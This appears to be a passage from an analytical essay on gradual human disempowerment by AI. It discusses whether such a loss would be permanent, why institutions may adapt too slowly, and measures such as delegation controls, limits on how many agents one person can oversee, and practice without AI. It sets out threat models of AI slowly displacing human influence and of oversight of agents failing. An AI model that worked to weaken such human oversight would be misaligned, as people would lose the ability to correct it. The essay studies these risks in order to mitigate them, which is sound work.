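P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × P(existential outcome, given the catastrophe) + P(existential outcome without a catastrophe)

The last term in the equation covers gradual disempowerment. Someone who estimates AI risk by adding up only pandemics, wars and failed power grids implicitly sets this term to zero. Leaving it out requires a reason, although the equation does not show that the term is large.

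Gradual disempowerment comes closest to passing the test, because the process that reduces people's influence also removes the usual means of regaining it. Strikes, tax revolts and mutinies work only when somebody needs workers, taxpayers or soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues show how these means could weaken, but they don't show that all of them would disappear in every country at once. A few countries that kept their institutions and skills could help others recover, unless competition had left them too poor or weak to do so.

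In the knowledge-collapse model, the loss is permanent only if knowledge falls below the level from which people would rebuild it without AI. Even below that level, a society might recover in ways the model leaves out, such as by paying people to learn. In Miotti's scenario, the loss would be permanent if nobody could run or replace the infrastructure without the AI that controlled it, and engineers could check this by trying to do so. In the ARCHES route, the loss does not need to be permanent, because a war or an engineered pandemic that killed a billion people would be a catastrophe even if the survivors were fully in control.

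It is hard to establish in advance whether a loss is permanent. The Sienickis note that failing to recover by a certain date does not prove that recovery is impossible. Earlier signs are easier to look for, such as how many organisations have a tested way of working without AI and how many people could carry it out. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of legislation. These would measure influence more directly than the tests of numeracy and attention proposed in ARCHES, though none has an agreed danger level.

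### Specialisation and slow institutions

Almost everyone already relies on farmers, surgeons and engineers whose work they could not do, and this specialisation has made societies richer and generally safer. One view is that relying on AI only extends this division of labour.

But people who depend on a farmer can usually offer something in return, and the farmer needs customers. They can also learn the skill from someone who has it. If AI took over both the farming and the customers' own jobs, they would have nothing to offer in return and nobody to learn farming from. The objection is convincing as long as AI replaces particular tasks and leaves people with others worth paying for, but it weakens as AI comes closer to doing nearly everything. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this breadth separates AI from weaving machines and calculators, which took over narrow tasks and let workers move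 to more complex ones.

A stronger objection is that institutions adapt. Governments have limited working hours, broken up monopolies and made dangerous industries safer, usually against the wishes of powerful companies. A gradual process should give them more time to respond than a sudden attack would. Early on, people still have the votes, money and jobs they need to insist on change.

Experience in aviation supports this only in part. After the loss of Air France 447, almost ten years passed before American airlines had to train pilots to recover from full stalls, even though the crash was well understood and simulators were available. A slow loss of human influence might never produce an event that everyone recognised as a disaster. Governments would also have to act while AI was making their economies more productive, and a country that acted alone could fall behind. Kulveit and colleagues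 therefore expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps unless countries coordinate. They also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this loss of human influence.

Institutions could still adapt, but their record suggests that they respond best to visible harm with a clear cause. They would therefore be more likely to prevent a repeat of a disaster than a decline that nobody had measured.

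### Keeping some tasks for people

People can also decide not to hand over everything. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a 2026 paper by Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, treats delegation as a series of decisions about who should do a task and who has authority and responsibility for it. It lists features of a task that should affect the choice, including how serious a failure would be, how easily someone could check the result, and whether they could undo it. For example, an AI could draft an email with little supervision, but sending it or making a financial trade would need stricter controls.

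They also discuss how many AI agents one expert can oversee without tiring or missing too many errors. The number depends on the task, and more critical work justifies more expensive supervision. They warn that agents passing work down a long chain may each follow instructions without questioning them, so that a small misunderstanding spreads. They propose designing agents that sometimes stop and ask a person to check, which helps only if the person can still judge the answer.

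Employers could also give people some tasks to keep them in practice. If AI adds 8 percentage points to adenoma detection, as in the pooled colonoscopy trials, and a hospital's doctors did one examination in ten without it, the hospital's average detection rate would fall by 0.8 points. That may be acceptable if it means doctors can work through an outage, but all the harm would fall on the patients examined without AI. Simulators avoid this problem where they are realistic enough.

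Nobody knows how much practice is enough. Unaided detection among the Polish endoscopists fell even though they often worked without AI, whatever the cause. The kind of practice also matters. Approving an AI's work all day does not keep a person able to do that work themselves, just as watching an autopilot did not keep pilots good at navigating.

Most organisations will probably keep too few tasks for their staff if left to themselves. A company that keeps such tasks pays the full cost, while much of the benefit goes to others through a reserve of skilled workers and a larger stock of shared knowledge. The same problem discourages learning in the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, and it is a good reason for regulators to require practice in critical jobs even if society is nowhere near a tipping point. Operators of essential services could start by running them without AI for a short period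 each year, where this is safe. This would give staff practice and show whether they could take over.

Such exercises would make it easier to recover from a failure or reverse a bad decision. They would do less about the problem Kulveit and colleagues describe, because practising skills does not make a government need its citizens' work again. To keep their influence, people would also need rights that do not depend on their usefulness, and some way to enforce those rights against institutions that could manage without their work.
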